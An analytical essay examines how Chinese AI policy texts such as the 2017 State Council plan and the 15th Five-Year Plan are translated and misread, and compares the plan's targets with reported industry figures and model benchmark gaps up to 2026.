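Each English translation can mislead. "Intelligent warfare" sounds like war that people fight cleverly. It can also be confused with military intelligence, for which Chinese has an unrelated word, 情报. Older readers associate "smart" with the guided bombs of the 1991 Gulf War, which in PLA terms belong to the previous stage. "Intelligentized" avoids these problems and keeps the sense of a process, but it looks like a technical term with a precise definition, which the PLA has never given it.

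The suffix 化 may be part of the reason the term is so hard to pin down, because it can describe a process that is one-tenth complete or nearly finished. An officer who writes that his brigade is carrying out 智能化 could mean that it has bought a few drones with image recognition or that AI now plans its operations. A sentence containing the word is therefore weak evidence of capability unless the author names some equipment.

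The Chinese government also uses 智能化 ("intelligentization") outside military contexts. In the AIDP, the State Council wants to move the economy and society "from digitization and networkization to intelligentization", in DigiChina's translation. Kania quotes the same term in connection with "social management", where it covers facial recognition and other means of keeping public order. An analyst who counts how often 智能化 occurs in Chinese government documents is therefore mostly counting references to factories, hospitals and police work.

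The noun that follows 智能化 also matters. 智能化战争 is intelligentized war, meaning the whole conflict, while 智能化作战 is intelligentized operations, or fighting. Dahm uses "intelligentized warfare" for both, as many English-speaking writers do. That is reasonable in an article for general readers, but texts about 作战 are a better starting point for someone who wants to know what a unit might do, since an essay on 战争 may stay at the level of history and politics.

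English writers translate 信息化, the name of the previous stage, as "informatized", "informationized" or "informationization", so a search for just one of these will miss much of the literature.

### A term that disappeared from the English

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), published in the US journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, the Japanese colonel Takagi compares two Party congresses to explain the growing importance of intelligentization. Takagi writes that Xi Jinping mentioned the word three times at the 20th Congress in October 2022, and that the concept did not come up at the 19th Congress in 2017. However, CSET researchers have quoted Xi urging the PLA to pursue intelligentization at the 2017 Congress.

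In the Chinese text of Xi's 2017 report, the section on the armed forces contains the words 加快军事智能化发展, "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", so CSET is right and Takagi's statement is mistaken.

The official English version may explain how someone could make this mistake. It translates the phrase as "speed up development of intelligent military", so a search for "intelligentization" finds nothing. It is only a guess that Takagi searched that text. Searching for "intelligent" instead would not fully solve the problem, because the official English version of the 2022 report translates the same Chinese word, in the passage on modernizing the force, as "the application of smart technologies". A reader of the two English reports could conclude that the Party had dropped one idea and taken up another, even though the Chinese term had stayed the same.

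Xi gave the instruction in public in October 2017, three months after the State Council issued the AIDP, so by 2023 the PLA had had about six years to act on it. Takagi has the top leadership taking up the concept at some point between the two congresses, which would make the instruction fairly new when PLA officers wrote about AI in 2023. Whatever the PLA had fielded by then therefore represents slower progress than his dates would suggest. His survey of *PLA Daily* articles from 2023 doesn't depend on the date, so the error doesn't affect it.

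### "Artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI"

The sharpest recent dispute is over 通用人工智能. 通用 means "in general use" or "for general purposes", and the whole term can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn any intellectual task a person can. It can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many kinds of tasks, as any widely used chatbot does in 2026.

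In April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. The South China Morning Post translated this as "artificial general intelligence". In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide chose "general artificial intelligence" and explained in a footnote that translators use three versions, depending on context. He also quoted the state-run *Economic Daily*, which defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A chatbot does not need all of these qualities, but the newspaper did not mention matching human beings.

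The argument became heated in October 2025, when the Jamestown Foundation published Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Johnson traced the pursuit of AGI to the State Council's 2017 plan, which listed research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theory of 通用人工智能. He followed the term through local programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai to the national "AI+" policy of August 2025, and concluded that AGI was now a goal of the Party leadership.

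The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* objected in 2026 that Johnson had relied on the term without addressing its two meanings, and that much of his evidence fitted general-purpose AI better. Some of Johnson's own quotations support this. He quotes a June 2025 industry ministry meeting at which officials called for both 通用大模型 and 行业专用大模型. The second phrase means large models for particular industries, so 通用 in the first must mean models that aren't limited to one industry. Johnson nevertheless took the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. He also counted the 2017 plan's call for 强泛化能力, "strong generalization capabilities", as a step towards general intelligence. In machine learning, generalization is a model's ability to handle data it has not seen before, and engineers want it even in a program that only reads license plates. His account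 of the plan is not quite consistent either, since he quotes 通用人工智能 from it but then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term by name.

Other parts of his case are stronger. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2020 with support from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its task is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. That comparison with humans makes AGI the natural translation there, whatever 通用 means elsewhere.

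William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET reject the distinction. They told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They added that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he thought people might misunderstand "GAI".

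Their account is good evidence that Chinese scientists can mean AGI by the term and often do, but it doesn't show that every official who uses it does. People who adopt a term may not mean what its coiners meant, and the Politburo sentence has no "AGI" in parentheses. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found a significant body of work on possible precursors of AGI, although most of the papers dealt with routine applications. That finding is better evidence that some Chinese scientists are working towards AGI than any translation of the 2017 plan.

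Rong and Hu's article is an easier case because they wrote out 通用人工智能 once, with "AGI" beside it, and then used only the English letters. The *PLA Daily*'s introduction to the article describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. But in a short afterword on the same page, the editor Ye Chaoyang returned to the Chinese term and contrasted it with specialized AI (专用), which suggests the meaning "general-purpose AI". A single page can therefore need both translations, and the translator wrote "AGI" in the article and "general-purpose AI" in the afterword.

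The latest translation dispute concerns the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, which includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能. A forum thread soon appeared titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. When another user pointed out that the term might mean general-purpose AI, the person who started the thread answered, "Certainly changes things." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) also favors "general-purpose" as the more direct translation, and reads "explore" as a sign that Beijing has not committed itself to any approach. But the verb could also suggest that the plan means AGI, since thousands of Chinese companies were already using general-purpose models by March 2026 and it would be odd to explore paths to something already in wide use. The phrase remains ambiguous, and half a sentence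 in a very long plan is weak evidence under either translation.

The answer matters for American policy. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If China is mainly trying to spread useful software through its economy, the United States would be racing towards something that is not China's main goal.

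### How to check a translation

The basic precaution is to keep the Chinese beside the English, at least for the words a conclusion depends on. Even a reader who doesn't know Chinese can search Xi's 2017 report for the characters 智能化 and find out in a minute that Takagi was mistaken. English articles that print the Chinese terms in parentheses, as Dahm's and Johnson's do, make such checks possible. Johnson's critics could answer him in detail because he quoted his evidence in the original Chinese.

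It also helps to compare independent translations. In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session on AI that China should make full use of its 新型举国体制. CSET's translation of the report by Xinhua (2025) has "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", while the version published by CSIS, another Washington research organization, has "new national system". An outsider learns almost nothing from the shorter CSIS wording. CSET's wording is clumsy and closer to an explanation than a translation, but it conveys that the state is to concentrate the whole country's resources on a task. The Chinese is probably straightforward where independent translations agree, so the terms most worth looking up are those they translate differently.

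Translators also disagree about the AIDP's goals for 2025. In DigiChina's translation, China will form "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by that year, while Kania wrote of mechanisms for "AI safety assessment". Chinese has one word, 安全, for both safety and security, but in English "security" suggests protection against spies and hackers, while "safety" suggests protection against accidents. In a 2017 comment on the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, Wei Dai complained that the translators had used "security" throughout the passage on supervising AI without asking which sense fitted. He retranslated the passage, mostly with "safety", and kept "security" where the text was about national security or computer networks. Readers who are already thinking about the PLA should be especially careful, because "AI security" in an English translation can look like a military subject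 when the Chinese officials were thinking of defective products.

When the versions disagree, other official texts can show how Chinese officials normally use the term. Rong and Hu denied that AGI is merely a technology of 赋能, "enabling" or "empowering". Their translator found the same word in the government's 2024 work report, where digital technology is to "empower" the economy, and later in the AI+ policy. It is the standard term for spreading technology through existing industries, so Rong and Hu were telling their fellow officers that AGI would do more than improve the weapons they already had. The texts compared have to be of a similar kind, though. A scientist's use of 通用人工智能 in a journal is weak evidence for what the Politburo meant by it.

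Machine translation has made much of this work easier. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* compares American and Chinese AI policy, with side-by-side Chinese and English texts that the newsletter produced using Anthropic's model Claude. Rong and Hu's translator also used AI, then edited the result by hand. A reader who knows no Chinese can now get a fluent translation of almost any *PLA Daily* article in seconds, along with a reasonable explanation of any word in it.

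A translation program can't recover information that the Chinese text leaves out. To put the 2030 goal into English, it has to write "a" or "the" before "center", and the reader can't tell from the result that it made a choice. It will list the alternatives if asked, but the reader has to know which word to ask about, and even a skilled translation can't show which meaning the State Council intended. Comparing versions from two programs is also a weaker check than it appears, because both have probably learned from the same published translations, including DigiChina's.

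Some ambiguities remain after every check, and an analyst should pass them on to the reader instead of choosing the version that suits the argument. For the 2030 goal, a report can say that the State Council wants China to be "a major, or the primary" world center of AI innovation, and that the Chinese word 主要 allows both. An analyst whose conclusion holds under only one reading should state which.

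## Telling targets from statements of fact in the 2017 plan

The State Council's sentence about 2030 is a goal, whether it meant "a major" or "the primary" AI innovation center. The plan also contains claims about China in 2017, orders to officials and complaints about what the country lacked, sometimes within a few lines of each other. American executives, journalists and officials have sometimes mistaken one kind of statement for another. These mistakes are easier to spot if you know how such plans are written and used in China.

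### Who writes a State Council plan

In his part of the analysis he wrote with colleagues, Rogier Creemers compared Chinese policymaking to a pyramid of champagne glasses. The leadership fills the top glass by naming the main tension of the period, which in 2017 was between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. Smaller problems spill down from that tension, and officials must solve them before the country can move to its next stage. Drafters who think this way look for every known problem that a technology might ease. AI might ease nearly all of them, so the plan covers fish farms and courtrooms as well as brain-inspired chips.

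The ministries had their own interests too. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, who wrote the second part of that analysis, thought the main push came from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had been losing influence. The plan tied AI to almost every important state science programme.

Scientists had been pressing for something similar. As Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed a programme called "AI 2.0", and in February 2017 the government added it to a list of 15 science "megaprojects". Two professors who advised on the plan said officials had rethought their AI strategy after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

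Creemers suspected that some phrases were in the plan only to placate agencies whose agreement the drafters needed. Outsiders can't tell which ones, so an item's appearance in one of the plan's long lists is poor evidence that it is a priority.

Drafters also reuse old goals. In May 2016, four agencies under the State Council issued a three-year AI plan, available in English as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. It called for Chinese AI technology and industry as a whole to be in step with the international level by 2018. Fourteen months later, the State Council set almost the same goal for 2020, though it called for an "advanced world level" rather than an "international" one. The drafters may have been raising the standard or just moving the date. Either way, anyone who reads these dates as forecasts has to explain why this one moved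 from 2018 to 2020.

### What local officials do with it

Matt Sheehan's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018) traces the plan from Beijing to the provinces and contrasts it with the high-speed rail network, on which the central government spent around $360 billion in a decade. Central officials designed that network, and state-owned companies built most of it. In AI, private companies were driving the work, so Beijing could not simply order the result.

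Sheehan accepted Creemers's comparison of the plan to a letter to Santa but thought it understated the plan's effect. In English, the plan's strategic objectives take up 530 words and its tasks 6,704. A mayor can do little with an objective like "lead the world by 2030", but the tasks include hundreds of things a city could buy, subsidize or try out. In Sheehan's reading, Beijing gives local officials the list and tells them, "surprise me". Provinces have no quotas to fill, and mayors can skip tasks that don't interest them, such as smart fisheries.

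Many officials did respond. Sheehan mentioned a police branch in Beijing that spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software to track people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered each firm that moved there 5 million yuan for research. Sheehan thought the officials wanted promotion, though he granted that the Party doesn't publish its criteria for promotion. He also expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption.

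This local activity is more relevant to some of the plan's goals than to others. MacroPolo later mapped a selection of the projects and found that local governments heavily favoured applications over basic research. Sheehan also made an exception for AI chips and military directives, which he thought Beijing controlled more directly. His account therefore applies better to police cameras and smart factories than to the PLA.

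The method is still in use after the 2017 plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes "AI+", the current campaign to spread AI through the economy, as mostly a rallying signal in its first months, before the State Council issued a more detailed plan in 2025.

### Four kinds of sentence

A sentence in the AIDP is a target if it, or the paragraph above it, gives a date that was still in the future in 2017. If there is no such date, the verb usually shows whether the sentence is an instruction or a description. Instructions tend to open with a bare verb and no subject, as in "establish" or "encourage". The remaining sentences describe China in 2017, favourably or unfavourably. Long sentences often mix several kinds, so it is safer to sort them clause by clause.

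| Kind | Typical wording | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 到2025年 (by 2025), 达到 (reach) | What the State Council wanted by that date |
| Instruction | 加快 (speed up), 建立 (establish), 鼓励 (encourage) | What officials were to work on, and often what China did not have enough of |
| Claim of achievement | 已 (already), 领先 (leading), 初步具备 (initially possesses) | What the drafters believed about 2017, or wanted others to believe |
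| Admission of weakness | 缺少 (lacks), 尚未 (not yet), 差距 (gap) | The same, from drafters who also wanted money to fix the problem |

The plan's boldest claim of achievement is that Chinese voice and visual recognition technologies lead the world, but it cites no company, test or rival. In the State Council's Chinese text, the same sentence continues with weaker claims. China "initially" has the ability to develop by leaps in swarm intelligence and several other fields, which is a claim about potential. Driverless vehicles and industrial robots are "gradually" entering practical use.

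Triolo and Webster found a Chinese lead in recognition technology plausible because large companies with many users have the data to train such systems. They also noted that a Chinese company could be the best in the world at processing Chinese but have no particular advantage in other languages. The claim concerns commercial technology, so it is weak evidence about the PLA's sensors.

The 2017 plan's more modest claim, that China ranked second in the world in AI papers and invention patents, is easier to check because anyone with a publication database can test it. But that ranking measures quantity, and the plan's next paragraph says that China lacked major original results.

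The plan's main admission of weakness is milder in English than in Chinese. DigiChina's translation describes China as "lacking major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and several other fields. The Chinese text says separately that China lacks major original results and that its gap with developed countries in those fields is fairly large (差距较大). The State Council was therefore admitting that China was well behind in chips and algorithms, which is a more serious weakness than a lack of original work on them.

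Admissions of weakness usually deserve more trust than boasts, because governments rarely invent facts that embarrass them. But a ministry that hopes to run a research programme has a reason to describe the gap as wide. Ding provides some outside support for the admission in this case. He compared China with the United States on hardware, data, algorithms and commercial activity, and found China behind on everything except access to data.

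The 2025 target for defence is easy to misread as a statement of fact. In DigiChina's translation, AI "will be widely used" in defence and four other fields, but Chinese verbs have no tense, and the original line has no word for "will". The date appears in the paragraph above. A translation program given only that line could reasonably produce "AI is widely used in national defence construction", which would look like an official statement that the PLA already uses AI widely.

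The plan's instructions differ in strength. The State Council wants officials to "promote" the rapid embedding of all kinds of AI technology in defence innovation, but it does not say which officials or set a deadline. It is much more specific about the plan's implementation office, which it places in the Ministry of Science and Technology and assigns duties. The office is therefore stronger evidence of intent.

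Some instructions in the 2017 plan also contain claims about the present. For example, the plan calls for creating world-leading companies in "fields of advantage" (优势领域) such as drones, speech recognition and image recognition. Creating the companies is a target, but "fields of advantage" implies that China is already strong in all three fields, including drones, which the plan's boast about recognition does not mention.

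The plan also tells officials to use traditional and new media to publicize new AI achievements quickly. Later announcements of success are therefore partly a way of carrying out the plan, and readers should look for other evidence before treating them as proof that it worked.

### Eric Schmidt's three dates

In November 2017, Eric Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. At a conference in Washington that month, he summarized the plan from memory, with three dates. He said he had read the strategy, and he attributed his summary to the Chinese government, telling the audience that it "said that" (Center for a New American Security 2017, transcript).

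| Schmidt | The plan's target | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2020, "they will have caught up" | AI technology and applications overall in step with the advanced world level | Little, except that a goal became a prediction |
| By 2025, "they will be better than us" | *Some* technologies and applications at a world-leading level | He dropped "some" and added a comparison with the United States |
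| By 2030, "they will dominate the industries of AI" | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level; an industry as competitive as any | Leading became dominating |

Schmidt's first clause is a fair summary of a goal. The second is the least accurate, since a country can lead in face recognition and lag in chips, which is roughly how the State Council described China in 2017. Schmidt could have supported the third with the State Council's hope of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", but that is a stock phrase, and the State Council never mentions the United States in the plan.

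The word "will" in the plan's English translation is partly the translators' choice. DigiChina used "will" for the 2020 and 2025 steps and "should" for the 2030 step, though the Chinese grammar is the same in all three.

Schmidt did not believe the timetable. When an audience member asked about the next five years, he assumed that the American lead would continue and that the two countries might be level at the end of that period, in about 2022. He found it hard to see how China could pass the United States by then. He was using the Chinese dates to argue for an American strategy, more research funding, and easier immigration for scientists.

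Journalists then changed the statement again. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* turned Schmidt's paraphrase of a Chinese goal into his own forecast, although further down the article quoted him as expecting the American lead to last another five years. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence* attributed the plan to the PLA, although the State Council, a civilian cabinet, had issued it. The article also said China's goals included overtaking the United States as soon as 2020, when the State Council's goal for that year was to draw level with it.

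### A trillion yuan of sales, or of spending

The other common mistake is to read the plan's target for the size of the AI industry as a spending commitment. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $150 billion at the 2017 exchange rate. The day after the plan came out, Pachal (2017), in *China thinks it can build better AI than Google by spending tons of money*, wrote that China was "willing to bet $150 billion", though in his next sentence he correctly described the figure as the size of the industry.

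Ding describes the target as gross output, meaning the value of what the industry produces. Most of that money would come from customers. The total would include a city's purchase of face-recognition cameras and a family's purchase of a robot vacuum cleaner, if the statisticians count it as AI. Ding calculated from a market research firm's 2017 figure that even the 2020 threshold of 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion, and easily confused with the $150 billion for 2030) required a tenfold increase in three years. The State Council also wanted the market to play the dominant part in funding AI.

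The most careful early estimate of the government's spending on AI research and development came from Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They started from the Ministry of Finance's accounts for 2018, which show 436.7 billion yuan of spending on research and development in all fields, and estimated how much of it went to AI.

For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,268 matches, which received about 3 per cent of the money. Using the foundation's own categories gave a share of between 1 and 3 per cent. For applied research and development, they read 40 calls for proposals covering 594 sub-projects, of which 22 met a strict definition of AI and 85 met a generous one. After allowing for the size of each programme, they estimated AI's share at 3 to 10 per cent. They applied these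 shares to the ministry's totals and estimated civilian spending on AI at between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion.

The military figure is much weaker. The ministry left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of it might be military and, following earlier research, that about 60 per cent was research and development. They assumed that the PLA devoted about the same share to AI as civilian agencies did, which gave an upper limit of $2.7 billion. Because they assumed the share, their figure can't show whether the PLA gave AI more or less priority than civilian agencies did.

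They estimated a total of $2 billion to $8.4 billion and asked readers to rely only on its order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence that public spending was a few billion dollars a year, and higher confidence that it was not tens of billions. That put China in the same range as the United States, whose government planned to spend about $5 billion for 2020, most of it at the Pentagon.

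Taking the $150 billion as yearly spending would give a figure at least 17 times too high. Spread over the 13 years to 2030, however, it would be about $11.5 billion a year, not far above the top of Acharya and Arnold's range. Pachal's bet may therefore be close to what the government eventually spends, but only by coincidence.

CSIS gives a higher figure, saying that national and local governments were "clearly" spending the equivalent of tens of billions of dollars to carry out the plan, and that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion). Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Acharya and Arnold estimated one year of research spending, while CSIS included all government spending on AI and cited pledges with no yearly breakdown.

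Pledges also overstate annual spending. Local governments often invest through "guidance funds", which put up some public money and aim to attract private investors. According to Acharya and Arnold, these funds had raised no more than a third of their announced targets by late 2018, and most planned to spend the money over as long as ten years. If the two regional pledges followed the same pattern, the $29.4 billion would come to about $1 billion a year. Even on generous assumptions, Acharya and Arnold thought all guidance funds together put at most $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018, and they didn't count this as research.

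### How these readings reached Washington

Large spending figures were already circulating among American officials. In July 2018, Air Force General VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish her method or say that the money was public or for research. Acharya and Arnold report that in 2019, two commentators in *The Hill* compared her $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned for AI research. The comparison made China look many times more committed, but Jamieson's figure was for total spending and the Pentagon's was only for research.

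A similar slip followed congressional testimony in 2023. AFCEA's *AI: China's Strengths and Weaknesses* reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was on track to spend about three times as much on AI as the US *government*. In TIME's account the comparison was with "the U.S.", which would include American companies. Including them changes the comparison a great deal. Kyle Chan told another House committee in April 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years.

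Wang also called AI "China's Apollo project", a comparison Creemers had rejected in 2017. The Apollo programme had one simple goal, to put someone on the Moon and bring them back, and everyone could see whether it had succeeded. The AIDP has hundreds of goals, many with no clear finish.

By July 2020 Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, according to the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020). That summer he warned that China would lead the world in AI unless the United States spent billions of dollars more on research, according to Vanian's *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (2020). This statement was better than the one from 2017 because he made the forecast in his own name and attached a condition to it.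 His chairmanship doesn't prove that the commission adopted his three dates.

Other witnesses have distinguished China's goals from its abilities. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the committee that China had ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030 but that these "outstrip its abilities". If he was referring to the AIDP, he added the rivalry with the United States himself, but he did not present the ambition as a fact about Chinese technology. Later in 2026, House appropriators drafted a bill that would require the State Department to report on Chinese AI using independent public benchmarks, as Dang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Such a report would be based on results rather than Beijing's plans.

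### Too much attention to the plan, or too little

Ding has made the fullest case that Americans read too much into the 2017 plan. In 2018 he disputed the idea that Chinese AI policy began with it. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council published the plan. He also rejected the idea of a single programme run from the top, since ministries, cities, companies and laboratories were all pursuing their own interests.

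His index of AI potential gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. He warned that the exact scores mattered less than the gap between them. China would match the United States only if access to data counted more than four times as much as each of the other three factors. In later testimony, published by CSET, he concluded that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI technology. Delaney reported that in 2023 he told a Senate committee that American analysts were also overestimating China's ability to put AI to use. He suggested looking at how widely China had adopted earlier information technologies.

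Ding's opponents, however, can find a good reply in his own evidence. Chinese plans come with money, and he noted that megaproject status in particular brings substantial funding. Kania made the same point in 2017, writing that the plan's detailed agenda and funding set it apart from mere rhetoric. Later developments also showed that the plan was more than a wish list.

Luong (2024) told a congressional commission that the AI megaproject began in 2018 and drew in a wide range of universities, companies and laboratories. That year's follow-up plan, which CSET translated as *Work Plan Unveiling the Key Tasks for Innovation in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2018), set goals for 16 fields, including drones and AI chips. It came with forms for companies that wanted state support.

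The State Council's 2017 plan called for breakthroughs in brain-inspired computing without defining what would count as one. By 2020, some of the plan's goals were being turned into specific research contracts. A draft call for proposals under the megaproject, *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, asked for a neural network of at least a million neurons that matched existing performance with about a tenth of the labelled data. It also required the winners to publish their code. These requirements are specific enough that a team could fail to meet them, which was hardly possible with the plan's wording. The call is still an instruction, and only the team's results would show whether anyone carried it out.

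It is hard to say how much of this activity the plan caused. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Tianjin's fund predates the plan, so it can't be a response to it unless city officials knew what was coming. To attribute activity to the plan, an analyst should therefore look for money or posts that appeared after July 2017 and cite it, as the 2018 work plan and the 2020 call both do.

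Signals from the central government can even prompt more spending than Beijing wants. In DigiChina's *Forum: Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes how Beijing is using the 2026 plan to try to stop local officials from wasting capital on ill-considered data centers. Local officials had built data centers in response to Beijing's enthusiasm for computing power, and some are now underused.

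## Comparing the plan's targets with results up to 2026

The State Council's 2020 and 2025 target dates have passed, so readers can now compare its targets with the results. The size of the core AI industry looks like the easiest target to check. The target was to exceed 400 billion yuan by 2025. In March 2026 Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, said the industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and already above the 1 trillion yuan set for 2030.

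### What the 1.2 trillion yuan proves

The minister's figure began as a projection. In mid-December 2025, Xinhua's *Research institute* (2025) reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under his ministry, expected the industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan that year. Eleven days later, a ministry conference put it at more than 1 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025). In January, a vice minister still "expected" 1.2 trillion (China Daily, 2026). Li then gave the number as a result, but by August Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) presented it as an estimate again. This sequence would be unexpected if statisticians had replaced the projection with a count. The ministry also has an interest in a large number, because it is responsible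 for developing the industry it measures.

In 2017 the State Council set separate thresholds for "core" and "related" industries but did not define the boundary between them. CAICT counts applications for particular sectors as core. These make up 55 per cent of its industry chain, and a strict reader might call many of them related industries. Without all of them, the core would be about 540 billion yuan, enough to meet the 2025 target but only about half of the 2030 one.

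City figures don't fit the national total either. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) puts the city's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half of the country's total. That implies about 700 billion nationally, whereas CAICT's growth rate for 2025 implies about 860 billion. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) gives more than 550 billion yuan for that city after growth of over 30 per cent, which implies roughly 420 billion in 2024. Together, the two cities' 2024 figures would exceed the national total implied by Beijing's figures. Shanghai may be using a wider definition, since its officials refer to the AI industry rather than the core AI industry.

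The growth since 2017 is even less certain. The State Council gave no baseline, so Caixin Global used a private firm's estimate of 15.2 billion yuan. Growth from that figure to 1.2 trillion would be about 79-fold, or 73 per cent a year for eight years. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) reported growth of only 13.9 per cent in 2023, which puts 2022 at about 508 billion. If all these figures were right, the industry would have doubled every year from 2017 to 2022, grown by 13.9 per cent in 2023, and then doubled again by 2025.

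Global Times quoted a ministry claim of 700 per cent growth between 2019 and 2022, which would fit the early doubling. But in the same article, another research centre under the ministry forecasts 600 billion yuan for 2026, with growth of 24.8 per cent a year. At that rate, the 2022 figure would be only about 250 billion yuan, half of what Yan's figures imply. The two centres are very unlikely to have counted the same companies, and a change in what people counted probably explains part of the 79-fold growth.

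Ding also described the target as gross output, which involves some double counting. If one firm sells a chip for 60 yuan and another puts it in a camera that sells for 100, gross output is 160 yuan, although customers have only received a 100-yuan camera. Dividing the ministry's 1.2 trillion yuan by GDP would therefore exaggerate AI's share of the economy. Value added avoids the double counting, and the National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) uses it to put the core digital industries at 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024.

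Still, the 2025 target appears to have been met, since even the low forecast for 2026 implies about 480 billion yuan in 2025. The claim that China has already reached its 2030 target depends on counting applications as part of the core AI industry.

### Goals without a number

The State Council wanted Chinese AI technology and applications as a whole to be in step with the advanced world level by 2020. It did not specify a field, a rival or an acceptable delay, so anyone assessing the result has to choose them. Language models are a reasonable choice because labs in China and the United States build them for much the same purposes. In a 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said that Chinese labs had matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about one and a half to two years after its release. China therefore missed the goal in language models. An official could reply that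 Chinese companies were level in face recognition and that the goal concerned the overall level, but nobody has defined how to average the two fields.

The 2025 goal was for *some* technologies and applications to be world-leading, so a single example is enough to meet it. Robotaxis are a candidate. In March 2026 the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang told DigiChina's forum that they had expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. A city count is a crude measure because it leaves out the number of rides, but this hardly matters, since China could have missed such a modest goal only if its AI had generally failed.

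The State Council also wanted laws and policies on AI by 2025. China issued rules on generative AI in 2023, but in August 2025 the State Council (2025) was still telling officials to "advance legislative work", so this goal is partly met.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The State Council wants China to be world-leading in AI theory, technology and applications as a whole by 2030. How far China is from that target depends heavily on the measure used.

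The most favourable measures come from well-known benchmarks, the standard tasks developers use to compare models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of each leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, and looked up when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed American models. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

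Moonshot had already been selling access since 23 October, 52 days after the equivalent American model came out. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that day that the model ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on another index from the same testing firm. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's method. China therefore leads the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

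Chinese models fall further behind American ones on tests their developers haven't seen. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. On a public mathematics test, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished software test, they scored 44 and 78. Scores on public tests can be inflated because developers can tune a model to the test, or the questions can leak into the training data.

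CAISI belongs to a rival government, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. DeepSeek conceded a lag of 3 to 6 months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

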